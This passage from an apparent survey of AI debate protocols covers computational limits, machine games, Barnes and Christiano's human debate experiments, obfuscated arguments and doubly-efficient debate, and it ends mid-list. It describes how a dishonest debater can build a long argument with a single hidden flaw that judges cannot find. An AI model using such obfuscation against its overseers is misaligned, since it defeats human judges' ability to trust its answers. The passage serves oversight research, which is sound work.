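The 2025 paper therefore measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's strategy. Bob's strategy is a circuit in which each gate may call Alice's strategy, and each call counts as one step, however much computation Alice uses to answer it. If she uses a network that takes ten times as much computation to run, each of Bob's calls can take ten times as much too. The theorem limits how many steps Bob needs. It doesn't require anyone to specify which problems are hard for the models, which is useful because Alice may choose subquestions that are much harder than the original question.

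Under a relative limit, Bob is guaranteed to be able to keep up with Alice if he has a certain amount of extra computation. This suits a developer who trains two copies of one model and can run Bob for longer. It does not protect a judge if Alice's abilities are far beyond what Bob can reach with the extra computation.

Economists have also studied players who can compute as much as they like but whose payoffs fall as they compute more. Halpern and Pass trace the two approaches to the 1980s, when Abraham Neyman limited players to simple machines and Ariel Rubinstein reduced players' payoffs for using more complicated ones. In Halpern and Pass's *machine games*, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends both on what the programs do and on how much computation they use.

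In one example, a player is asked whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If it isn't, then for a long enough number the calculation costs more than the extra dollar, and the player should decline.

Penalties for computation can also make players more cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, standard theory predicts that both players will betray each other in every round. Now suppose that using memory lowers a player's payoff, the game is long and later rounds count for less. Halpern and Pass show that it can be an equilibrium for both players to start by cooperating and then copy each other's previous move, so they cooperate throughout. A player could gain by betraying the other in the last round, but keeping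 track of the rounds would lower their payoff by more than the betrayal would add.

However, a game may have no Nash equilibrium when computation reduces the players' payoffs. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player's payoff is reduced by 1 for using a program that always plays the same move and by 2 for using one that randomises. A player who randomises could switch to whichever single move does best against the opponent. This would do at least as well in the game and reduce the deduction by 1, so neither player can be randomising in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

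There may be no equilibrium even if the first 10,000 steps are free. A program that tosses fair coins and always stops within a fixed number of steps can't play each move with a probability of exactly one third, because its probabilities are all fractions whose denominator is a power of two. A program that keeps tossing for as long as it needs to make the probabilities exact will sometimes run past the free steps. The players can still come very close to an equilibrium by stopping after 10,000 tosses. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, face finitely many possible inputs and can randomise for free.

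Debaters' incentives would also change if using computation reduced their payoffs. Suppose Alice gets 0 for telling the truth, 1 for a lie that Bob doesn't check and −1 for a lie that he does. Bob gets the negative of her payoff, minus ½ if he checks. If Alice never lies, Bob does best by never checking, but then she gains by lying. In equilibrium, he checks half the time and she lies a quarter of the time. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because the ½ Bob loses by checking doesn't go to Alice.

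The debate protocols of 2023 and 2025, and the 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, limit the debaters' computation rather than penalising them for using it. Limits keep the game zero-sum and are closer to how developers train models. A developer fixes the size of the network and how long it may run, then rewards it according to the judge's verdict. If each debater has finitely many strategies and can randomise among them without penalty, a Nash equilibrium always exists, but it may not be honest.

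Neither machine games nor restricted games account for the computation needed to find a good strategy. Halpern and Pass say explicitly that their players' payoffs don't reflect the work of deciding which program is best. They suggest that a more realistic player would start with a few programs it understood and could think of more at some loss of payoff, like a chess player looking for interesting lines. In debate, training has to find the good strategy, and a theorem about a restricted game doesn't show that training will succeed.

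## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people in place of the AI systems, looking for rules under which an honest debater would reliably beat a dishonest one. They countered most dishonest tactics by changing the rules, but they found no way to counter a long argument for a false answer when neither debater could locate the argument's flaw.

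### Debates about physics puzzles

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the project's first half-year. The debaters understood the physics and the judges didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

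At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen no argument, or only one explanation. But the workers tended to rush, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not reliably pick the right answer. The team dropped the comparison and instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

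Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 post, which BlueDot Narrated recorded as *Debate Update*, describes the later work. By then they accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. Neither report gives the number of debates or how often the judges were right, so we can't tell how close any set of rules came to the target.

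### Dishonest tactics and the rules that answered them

The table lists the main tactics and the rules that Barnes and Christiano adopted in response.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Avoiding questions and steering the debate away from a weak point | Divide the debate into rounds, each about one claim and one objection to it |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer |
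| Using a word in different senses in different parts of the argument | Cross-examination |
| Asking the same question over and over to force a draw | Charge a debater part of their score for choosing what to discuss next |
| Overstating a probability | Use a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities |

In each round of the 2019 version, each debater supported their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the final round won the debate, so the judge had to decide only one narrow question.

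Debaters lose points each time they choose the next topic, which favours a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater can choose the topic several times, reach the mistake, and win back more points than they lost. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing topics to attack a sound argument only loses points, because there is no mistake to reach.

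The scoring rule matters when the truth is uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98%, and Alice says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the outcome the higher probability wins, Alice wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, Bob scores about 0.02 points less than Alice when the claim is true but 5.3 more when it is false, so he averages about 0.09 points more than she does.

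Dealing with ambiguity required a more elaborate rule. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together don't. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and the ice and air together when the honest debater denied that the water would spill. The character limit made this switch hard to explain to a judge.

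Cross-examination deals with this in four steps:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient.
3. The opponent can ask the same question several times. If the answers conflict, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.
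4. If the answers agree, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning.

(The 2026 paper on how little a judge needs to read uses the same name for a different technique, which involves no saved copies.)

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She says that three of them are no larger than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. Without cross-examination, she can choose the first meaning when Bob disputes the count of two and the second when he disputes the total. With cross-examination, Bob can ask the saved copy whether 5 is included, then attack whichever claim the answer makes false.

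Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team proposed two substitutes for use with human debaters. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can go back and replay the debate from that point. Alternatively, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement can answer in the debater's place.

If the debaters have unlimited computation, cross-examination also expands the problems a debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a judge could trust such a proof without reading all of it, as long as a person could understand each step.

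### The tactic that remained

All these rules help an honest debater expose a flaw only after the debater has found it. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its jet went farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the faulty step.

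Barnes and colleagues didn't want to let the judge decide that the perpetual-motion argument is more convincing, because debate is supposed to save judges from weighing two large arguments about a subject they don't understand.

In August 2020 the team still expected honest debaters to win. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes sought people "very good at argumentation and deception" to debate against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to assess the final round. By December, she and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, and that they had no fix for this problem.

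Irving and colleagues had already recognised that optimal play might be too hard for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano also observed that people could create situations where it was too hard, using ordinary language and in a way that was difficult to tell apart from honest play. Their evidence is a set of worked examples. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment, but had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could become good at writing them with practice.

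### Hiding a factor

The clearest example of such an argument comes from factoring. The number 8,633 is 89 × 97, but both debaters can learn that it isn't prime without finding either factor. For any prime *p* other than 2, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves 7,020, so 8,633 can't be prime. A computer can find this remainder with 13 squarings and 5 doublings, but the result gives no clue to the factors.

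Alice nevertheless claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor from 2 to 92, because 93 × 93 is more than 8,633. So she claims that it has no factor in that range, and splits the range in two. Bob picks the part he says contains a factor, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left.

| Round | Alice says neither range contains a factor | Range that does |
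|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–47; 48–92 | 48–92 |
| 2 | 48–70; 71–92 | 71–92 |
| 3 | 71–81; 82–92 | 82–92 |
| 4 | 82–87; 88–92 | 88–92 |
| 5 | 88–90; 91–92 | 88–90 |
| 6 | 88–89; 90 | 88–89 |
| 7 | 88; 89 | 89 |

To win, Bob has to name the right range seven times in a row. Guessing gives him a 1 in 128 chance. If he can always name the right range, his choices lead him to 89, which is a factor of the number. So a strategy that reliably beats Alice on every such number would also be a method for factoring.

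With a number this small, Bob can try every possible factor. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number with two large prime factors. The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so the debate lasts 1,024 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹. If he can test 2⁶⁰ numbers himself, about a billion billion, he has to guess in only 964 rounds, but his chance is still about 6 × 10⁻²⁹¹. Much faster factoring methods exist, but they are also too slow for numbers of this size, which is why cryptographers use such numbers.

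In the debate about counting primes, Alice needed the true counts to keep her error in one half of the range. Here she only has to keep splitting the range, which she can do without knowing anything about the factors, so making the debaters equally strong doesn't protect the judge. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because a saved copy of Alice doesn't know where the factors are and will consistently say that no range contains one. If Bob has to give up points to choose each range, he loses even more.

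Bob can also make his own argument by showing the result of the remainder test and proving that the test is correct. But Alice can reply, as he did, that one of his steps must be wrong although she can't tell which.

The judge can resolve this case because the proof that the test works is short. If it contained a mistake, Alice should be able to find it, whereas nobody expects Bob to find a factor of RSA-2048. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't believe this particular example would defeat debate.

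### The general form

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion *F* with *N* subclaims that together imply it:

*s*₁ and *s*₂ and … and *s*ₙ ⇒ *F*

The symbol ⇒ means "implies". Since *F* is false and the inference is valid, at least one subclaim is false. The argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that *F* is false, there are too many subclaims to check, only a few of them are false, and neither debater knows which ones. If exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, the most Bob can honestly say about a given subclaim is that it has a 1 in *N* chance of being false.

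Barnes and Christiano show how to use logic to build such an argument for any false *F*. Alice picks a statement *X* that has an even chance of being true, and claims both *X* and *X* ⇒ *F*. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Since *F* is false, *X* ⇒ *F* is false exactly when *X* is true. So exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, but someone who doesn't know whether *X* is true can't tell which.

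She then supports each claim the same way, using two more even-chance statements, *Y* and *Z*. For *X*, she claims *Y* ⇒ *X* and (*Y* ⇒ *X*) ⇒ *X*. For *X* ⇒ *F*, she claims *Z* ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*) and (*Z* ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*). Again, exactly one of the four claims is false:

| Facts that nobody knows | The false claim |
|---|---|
| *X* true, *Z* true | *Z* ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*) |
| *X* true, *Z* false | (*Z* ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*) |
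| *X* false, *Y* true | *Y* ⇒ *X* |
| *X* false, *Y* false | (*Y* ⇒ *X*) ⇒ *X* |

Each further level doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After 20 levels, there are 1,048,576 claims to search.

A judge would probably wonder why Alice was bringing up unrelated statements, so in a physics debate she needs subclaims that sound like part of an honest explanation. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, she chooses a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and strong enough to support her answer if she can assume it. She then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true, or she has collected so many false assumptions that supporting her answer is easy.

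They wrote arguments like this about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every subclaim.

### What the judge learns when Bob finds nothing

When Bob can't find an error, the judge doesn't know whether the argument is sound or the error is just hard to find. Let *f* be the chance that Bob would expose a flaw if there were one. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is as likely to be sound as not, and Bob then exposes nothing, the probability that it is sound becomes

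1 / (2 − *f*)

If an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and Bob would find a flaw in an unsound one with probability *f*, then his failure to find a flaw raises the chance that it is sound by an amount that depends on *f*. If *f* is 1, the argument is certainly sound. If *f* is 0.95, the chance is about 95%. But if an unsound argument has one false subclaim among a million, and Bob can check only one at random, *f* is one in a million and the chance stays barely above 50%.

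The judge can't use this formula without knowing *f*, which the debaters disagree about. Suppose Alice is honest this time and gives a long, correct argument. Bob can dishonestly say that it contains an error he can't find. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is too unlikely to matter, and another who says there probably is one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

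The judge can't use a fixed rule for cases where Bob says that Alice's argument contains an error but can't identify it. If Bob always wins these cases, he can defeat any long true argument, and if he always loses them, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, which is a flawed argument whose error Bob can't find.

Checking steps at random helps only if the argument is short or flaws are common. To reach 95% confidence in a million-step argument that may contain a single flaw, the judge would have to check about 947,000 steps. But if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of its steps are false, 300 random checks are enough.

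The scoring rule for probabilities doesn't avoid this either. If Alice gives each step a 100% chance of being true, Bob can score better on average by giving each step 99.9999%. But his advantage appears only when the debate reaches the false step, about once in a million debates.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would reveal any problem with it. This is possible if the argument is small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or if the argument fails only when it has many flaws. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also relies on arguments that small errors can't overturn.

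### Could a judge recognise obfuscated arguments?

If obfuscated arguments are rare outside cryptography, or look different from honest ones, judges could learn to reject them. Barnes and Christiano think judges could do this with claims like "this number has no factor in this range". They considered two possible warning signs in the physics arguments, but found that honest arguments can have both.

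An obfuscated argument is long and depends on every step. Barnes and Christiano drew part of the tree of subquestions for an honest argument, and it had around 30 subquestions when less than half complete. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities at the ends of the branches was about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable".

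The other is that nobody would actually have reached the conclusion through the argument. But an honest expert often reaches a conclusion through intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson can't assess, and has to give the judge a longer argument instead. That argument may be just as far from how the expert originally reasoned.

The choice of questions might still make the problem look more common than it is. *Thinking Physics* puzzles are meant to be confusing, and someone who can solve one by a particular method may be unable to judge a different method. Physicists who had practised on such puzzles for a few weeks might find flaws that these debaters missed, but according to a reply in the comments on the post, nobody had tested this systematically. Alice would benefit from practice too, though, and could choose harder subclaims. The same reply points out that AI systems may be better at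 this tactic than people. The examples show that such arguments exist outside cryptography, but not how often a strong opponent would fail to refute them.

Giving Bob more time would help if finding the flaw took ten times as much work as writing the argument. It would not help with RSA-2048, where the gap is far too large for any feasible amount of extra time to close. How much extra time would help in practice therefore depends largely on whether gaps that large are common in the subjects where people would want to use debate.

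The debaters could also make predictions for the judge to test. The judge could melt some ice to find out what happens when it melts, but that would answer the original question without the debate. If the question is whether a plan would be disastrous, the judge can't try it out. The judge would have to test one of the subclaims instead, and Bob doesn't know which one is false.

A commenter on the post proposes another solution, in which the honest debater starts a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This works only if the honest debater can justify the suspicion. An experienced physicist, for example, might say that problems like this are usually simpler to solve using energy than forces, but have no proof beyond having solved many problems.

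Barnes explained to Filan why such experience is hard to debate. A model could claim that a rule of thumb worked on both halves of its training data and invite its opponent to challenge either half. But neither debater will remember how well the rule worked on each example, so neither can find the half where the claim is false. This claim has the same structure as Alice's claim about factors.

Barnes and Christiano suggested a separate method, imitative generalisation, for this kind of knowledge. It would search for an explicit set of rules about the world that people find plausible in advance and that fits the training data. Barnes told Filan that they had no version that seemed likely to work.

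### A limit on what debate can do

Debate could still be useful without revealing everything a model knows. People can't put everything they know into words, even when they are trying to help. If developers mainly want to detect dangerous plans, it may be enough that the important objections to those plans have short arguments.

This is a reasonable defence if the judge also rejects long, fragile arguments. Otherwise, Alice can use them to win with false answers on questions that debate can't handle. Rejecting them preserves soundness but gives up some completeness, because honest debaters will lose when only such arguments support the true answer. Barnes and Christiano believe that this is the case for many important decisions. They say that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something, but can much less often write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step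 by step in a reasonable time.

They also describe the limit in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is like NP except that the program checking the proof may make random choices. Complexity theorists expect MA to be much smaller than PSPACE, let alone NEXP.

A commenter suggests having both debaters write out their full arguments first, so that each can quote unsupported steps from the other's. The reply is that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which again gives MA. Doubly-efficient debate also has the debaters write out the whole argument. The judge still benefits, because a model can write and check arguments far too long for a person to read, but the argument has to be small compared with the computation available for training.

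Researchers who want to rely on debate still consider obfuscation an unsolved problem. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues listed a solution to it among the requirements for debate to give AI systems the right training goal.

### The same problem in amplification

Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions for an AI system, has no opponent who must find a flaw to win. But a commenter on the BlueDot Narrated post argues that the method has an equivalent problem when the system can't answer some of the subquestions.

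Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 has any factors, so they split the possible factors into smaller and smaller ranges and ask a model whether each range contains one. The right answer is "no" for almost every small range, so a model that knows nothing about the factors can say "no" each time and be almost perfectly accurate. Combined, its answers imply that RSA-2048 is prime, which is false. Someone might have to work through all the subquestions to distinguish this set from a good one with correct answers.

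Amplification doesn't reward an opponent for choosing a misleading split, so errors of this kind might be less common than in debate. But if one occurred by accident, spot checks would be just as unlikely to catch it.

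## Writing the whole argument out: doubly-efficient debate

Obfuscated arguments rely on subclaims that neither debater can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) rule out such arguments by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check one at a time. They call the method doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited computation. The name comes from earlier work on delegating computation, in which someone gives a long calculation to an untrusted computer and checks the result in far less time than the calculation took.

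### Pointing to one wrong step

The debate is about the output of a program, *M*, which all the parties have. *M* can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps may require human judgement. Alice claims that *M* outputs yes, and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step of *M*.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and at the earlier results it uses. If the step is an ordinary instruction, the judge carries it out. If it needs a human judgement, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

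If *M* outputs yes, Alice can copy down the true run, and every step will pass. If *M* outputs no, her record must differ from the true run somewhere. At the first step where they differ, all the earlier results are correct, so applying the instruction to them gives the true result, which is not what Alice wrote. Bob finds this step by running *M* himself and comparing the two records.

Obfuscation fails because Bob can compute the correct result of every step. Finding the flaw takes him about as much computation as running *M* once, and Alice can't increase that amount, however powerful she is. She could still try to argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out ranges of factors, but she would have to write out every division, and there are far too many.

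### A bill with 1,000 clauses

In the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen explains why laws drafted by an AI system would take a lot of work to check. Robert Moses never held elected office, but he wrote New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. To be sure an AI system had not done the same, expert lawyers would have to read everything it wrote.

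Suppose a bill has 1,000 clauses. *M* goes through them in order and records after each one whether the bill is still acceptable. It records "acceptable" if the previous result was "acceptable" and a person would say that the new clause gives nobody an improper power. Clause 618 gives someone an improper power, but Alice claims that the whole bill is acceptable.

- Alice writes 1,000 results, all of them "acceptable".
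- Bob predicts what a person would say about each clause, reaches clause 618 and points to that step.
- The judge sees that result 617 is "acceptable" and shows clause 618 to a person, who says that it gives someone an improper power. Bob wins.

The person has given one judgement. If the bill had been sound, the person would also have given just one, agreeing with Alice about whichever step Bob chose. Without the debaters, a person reading the clauses in random order would need about 500 judgements on average to find the bad one, and 1,000 to confirm that a bill had none. With a million clauses, the debaters would do a thousand times as much work, but the person would still give only one judgement.

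Alice's results from step 618 onwards are all false, but her only error is at step 618. Clause 619 is harmless, so "acceptable" is the right result for step 619 given what she wrote for step 618, and Bob would have lost if he had pointed to step 619.

The example assumes that Bob can predict people's answers perfectly. If he were wrong about one clause in a hundred, he would expect about ten harmless clauses to fail as well as clause 618. If he couldn't tell which predictions were wrong, he would choose the right clause only about one time in eleven. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming more accuracy than AI systems will have, and leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough.

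People take part only in training, where their judgements decide the reward. When the trained system answers a real question, Alice and Bob still debate, but nobody judges the debate. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### The definition

A (*P*ₜᵢₘₑ, *V*ₜᵢₘₑ, *q*)-debate protocol consists of three programs, *A*, *B* and *V*, which can all query an oracle that represents human judgement. *A* and *B*, the honest strategies for Alice and Bob, each run in time *P*ₜᵢₘₑ. The judge, *V*, runs in time *V*ₜᵢₘₑ and queries the oracle *q* times. The protocol decides a problem with completeness *c* and soundness *s* if, however long the opponent computes, *V* outputs 1 with probability at least *c* when *A* defends a true claim and at most *s* when *B* attacks a false one. The constants satisfy 1 ≥ *c* > ½ > *s* ≥ 0.

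A protocol is doubly efficient if *P*ₜᵢₘₑ is polynomial in the length of the question, *V*ₜᵢₘₑ grows at most linearly with the lengths of the question and of an oracle query, and *q* grows more slowly than the question's length, or ideally not at all.

The completeness and soundness conditions bound Alice's payoff at equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the debate as a zero-sum game in which her payoff is the probability that *V* outputs 1. If the right answer is yes, every Nash equilibrium must give her at least *c*, because otherwise she would switch to *A*. If it is no, every equilibrium must give her at most *s*, because otherwise Bob would switch to *B*. These bounds still hold if the debaters can use only programs that run in time *P*ₜᵢₘₑ, since *A* and *B* are among them. In the earlier game with checking and guessing, both debaters lied because checking took more computation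 than they had. Here, checking takes about as much computation as answering honestly.

### The theorems

The table gives the bounds for a program that takes *T* steps. *S* is the amount of memory it uses, *l* is the length of a question put to a person, and *K* measures how much small changes in people's answers affect the output.

| Theorem | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
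|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1: fixed answers, limited memory | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 5.3: fixed answers, with cross-examination | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 6.2: random answers, with cross-examination | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

O(1) means a number that does not grow with *T*. In the first two protocols, the judge asks at most one question.

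Theorem 5.1 uses the halving method from the proof that debate can decide PSPACE. In each round, Bob reruns the disputed part of the program to pick a false half. This takes *T* steps in the first round, and the number halves each round after that, so the total is below 2*T*. Bob could not do this in the earlier example with 100 bits of memory, because the run could last 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Theorem 5.3 covers the protocol used for the bill. Its bounds include log *T* because specifying one position in a record of *T* steps takes about log₂ *T* bits. The judge has to find at most about *l* earlier results. "Cross-examination" here includes both the questioning of separate copies described earlier and letting the judge read only selected parts of the record. Developers can get the effect of a separate copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context.

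### When people give different answers

Different people may give different answers to the same question. Theorem 6.2 therefore treats each human judgement as random, as if the judge picked a person at random and asked them, so the output of *M* is random too. The right answer to the original question is yes if *M* outputs 1 with probability above two thirds, and no if that probability is below one third.

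Alice can't simply write down the results in this case, because she could claim that every random answer happened to go her way. The debaters instead produce each result together:

1. Alice states the probability that the result of the step is 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using cross-examination so that neither number depends on the other. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
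3. The result is 1 if this number is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute the probability. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. If he never stops it, the last result is the verdict.

If either debater chooses a number uniformly at random, the combined number is uniformly random, so the other debater can't control the result. This solves the problem with random processes that the 2018 paper left open, at least for processes short enough to write out.

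Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan includes finding the relevant studies, discarding any with clear methodological flaws, and analysing the rest. Alice discards one study and says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

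However, the judge can't detect very small errors in a probability, and Alice could make one at every step. The theorem therefore assumes that *M* is *K*-Lipschitz. Let *O* be the real oracle and *O*′ any other oracle. For every input,

|Pr(*M* outputs 1 using *O*) − Pr(*M* outputs 1 using *O*′)| < *K* × *δ*

where *δ* is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes to any question. When *K* is small, slightly wrong probabilities can only slightly change the verdict, even if they are wrong at every step.

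Averages are stable in this sense. If *M* picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports their answer, an error of 0.1 percentage points in each person's probability of saying yes changes *M*'s probability of outputting yes by at most 0.1 points, so *K* is about 1. If *M* instead reports whether an odd number of them say yes, *K* is about 1,000, as large as the number of answers it uses. Raising each person's chance of saying yes from 0 to 0.1% raises the chance of an odd number from 0 to 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such a question almost meaningless, since one person's mistake reverses the answer.

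The judge needs O(*K*²) judgements, so the theorem saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. Every program that takes *T* steps satisfies the condition with *K* roughly equal to *T*, but the judge would then need more judgements than *M* does.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which presents protocols with only one AI system, instead requires the output to stay the same when a small fraction of the answers change completely. A program that collects 1,000 answers but reports only the first has a *K* of about 1 yet fails this requirement, because changing one answer can reverse its output.

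In the proof of Theorem 6.2, *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and Bob stops the debate when Alice's probability differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*). If he never stops it, the debate is almost certain to be a faithful run of *M* with an oracle that differs from the real one by less than 1/*d*. The Lipschitz condition then limits the change in the output probability to 1/150. After allowing for sampling errors, an honest Alice wins at least three fifths of the time when her claim is true, and Alice wins at most two fifths of the time against an honest Bob when it is false.

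The number of judgements does not depend on *T*, but it is very large. When Bob disputes a probability, the judge in the proof collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers, which is about 19.9 million even with *K* = 1. The number is this large mainly because the judge has to estimate the true probability to within a twelfth of a percentage point. Running a 1,000-step program directly with real people would take far fewer judgements, at most 1,000, and the proof doesn't give a practical sample size for the debate.

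Irving also wrote a version of Theorem 6.2 and its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. This version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol's correctness and counts oracle queries but no other computation, and its constants differ from the paper's. In the announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

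### When Alice supplies the plan

So far, we have assumed that everyone has the instructions *M* in advance. But often the AI system has to find the solution itself. For example, the caffeine researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps, and leave Alice to devise, justify and carry out a plan.

Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 cover this case. Alice first states a *witness*, here the plan and its justification. *M* now contains instructions for checking a witness, such as going through each part of the plan to see whether it is clearly correct and then carrying it out. The debaters hold the same debate as before about whether *M* accepts Alice's witness. With fixed human answers, this covers every problem in NP with access to the oracle, and with random answers every problem in MA with such access, provided that *M* is *K*-Lipschitz. The bounds are those of Theorems 5.3 and 6.2. (Theorem 7.1 gives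 the debaters' time as O(*T*), but its proof relies on the O(*T* log *T*) protocol.)

Alice now chooses her own argument, as she does when she obfuscates. But if her claim is false, *M* rejects every witness she could offer, so Bob only has to run *M* on the one she chose.

The time bound is for an honest debater who already has a witness, so it doesn't include the work of finding one. If Alice can't find a good plan, she may lose even when the correct answer is yes. A verdict against her is therefore weaker evidence than a verdict for her.

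### Arguments too long to write out

The debaters must be able to produce the whole record, even though a person reads very little of it. In the bill, two harmless-looking clauses might together give someone an improper power. To catch this, *M* would have to judge every pair of clauses, which takes 499,500 judgements. Judging every group of three takes about 166 million, and every group of ten about 2.6 × 10²³. The person would still give only one judgement, but no model could write out the record for groups of ten. An AI system trained on millions of legal documents might notice the dangerous combination almost at once, but be unable to show in a few checkable steps that it hadn't missed another.

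*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into steps a human can judge. Brown-Cohen replies with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held belief that a simple standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so translating one into the other should take only polynomially more steps.

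But a polynomial can be enormous. Brown-Cohen's example is *n*¹⁰⁰, which would turn ten steps of the AI system's reasoning into 10¹⁰⁰ human-judgeable steps. The theorems would still apply, because *n*¹⁰⁰ is polynomial, but nobody could run the debate. He suggests this might happen when a model learns an efficient rule of thumb in training, but justifying it to a person would take a number of steps comparable to the size of the training data.

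Doubly-efficient debate therefore leaves out two kinds of problems that people might want to use debate for. The first is problems whose full computation is too long for anyone to run, such as finding the exact number of primes up to 2²⁰⁰. The 2018 protocol covers these in theory, because its debaters never write the computation out. The second is problems that the model can solve quickly by methods people can't check directly.

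### Why recursion comes back

To cover the second group, the debaters would have to argue in the model's own, shorter steps and translate only the disputed ones. The post describes this with two oracles, *H* for human judgement and *D* for what the AI system knows. Either can answer "I don't know", but *D* can answer everything that *H* can. Another program translates any question to *D* into steps that a human can judge.

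Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps, each a question to *D*, and each takes 1,000 human-judgeable steps to justify. A complete record would have a million steps. The debaters could try this instead:

1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps.
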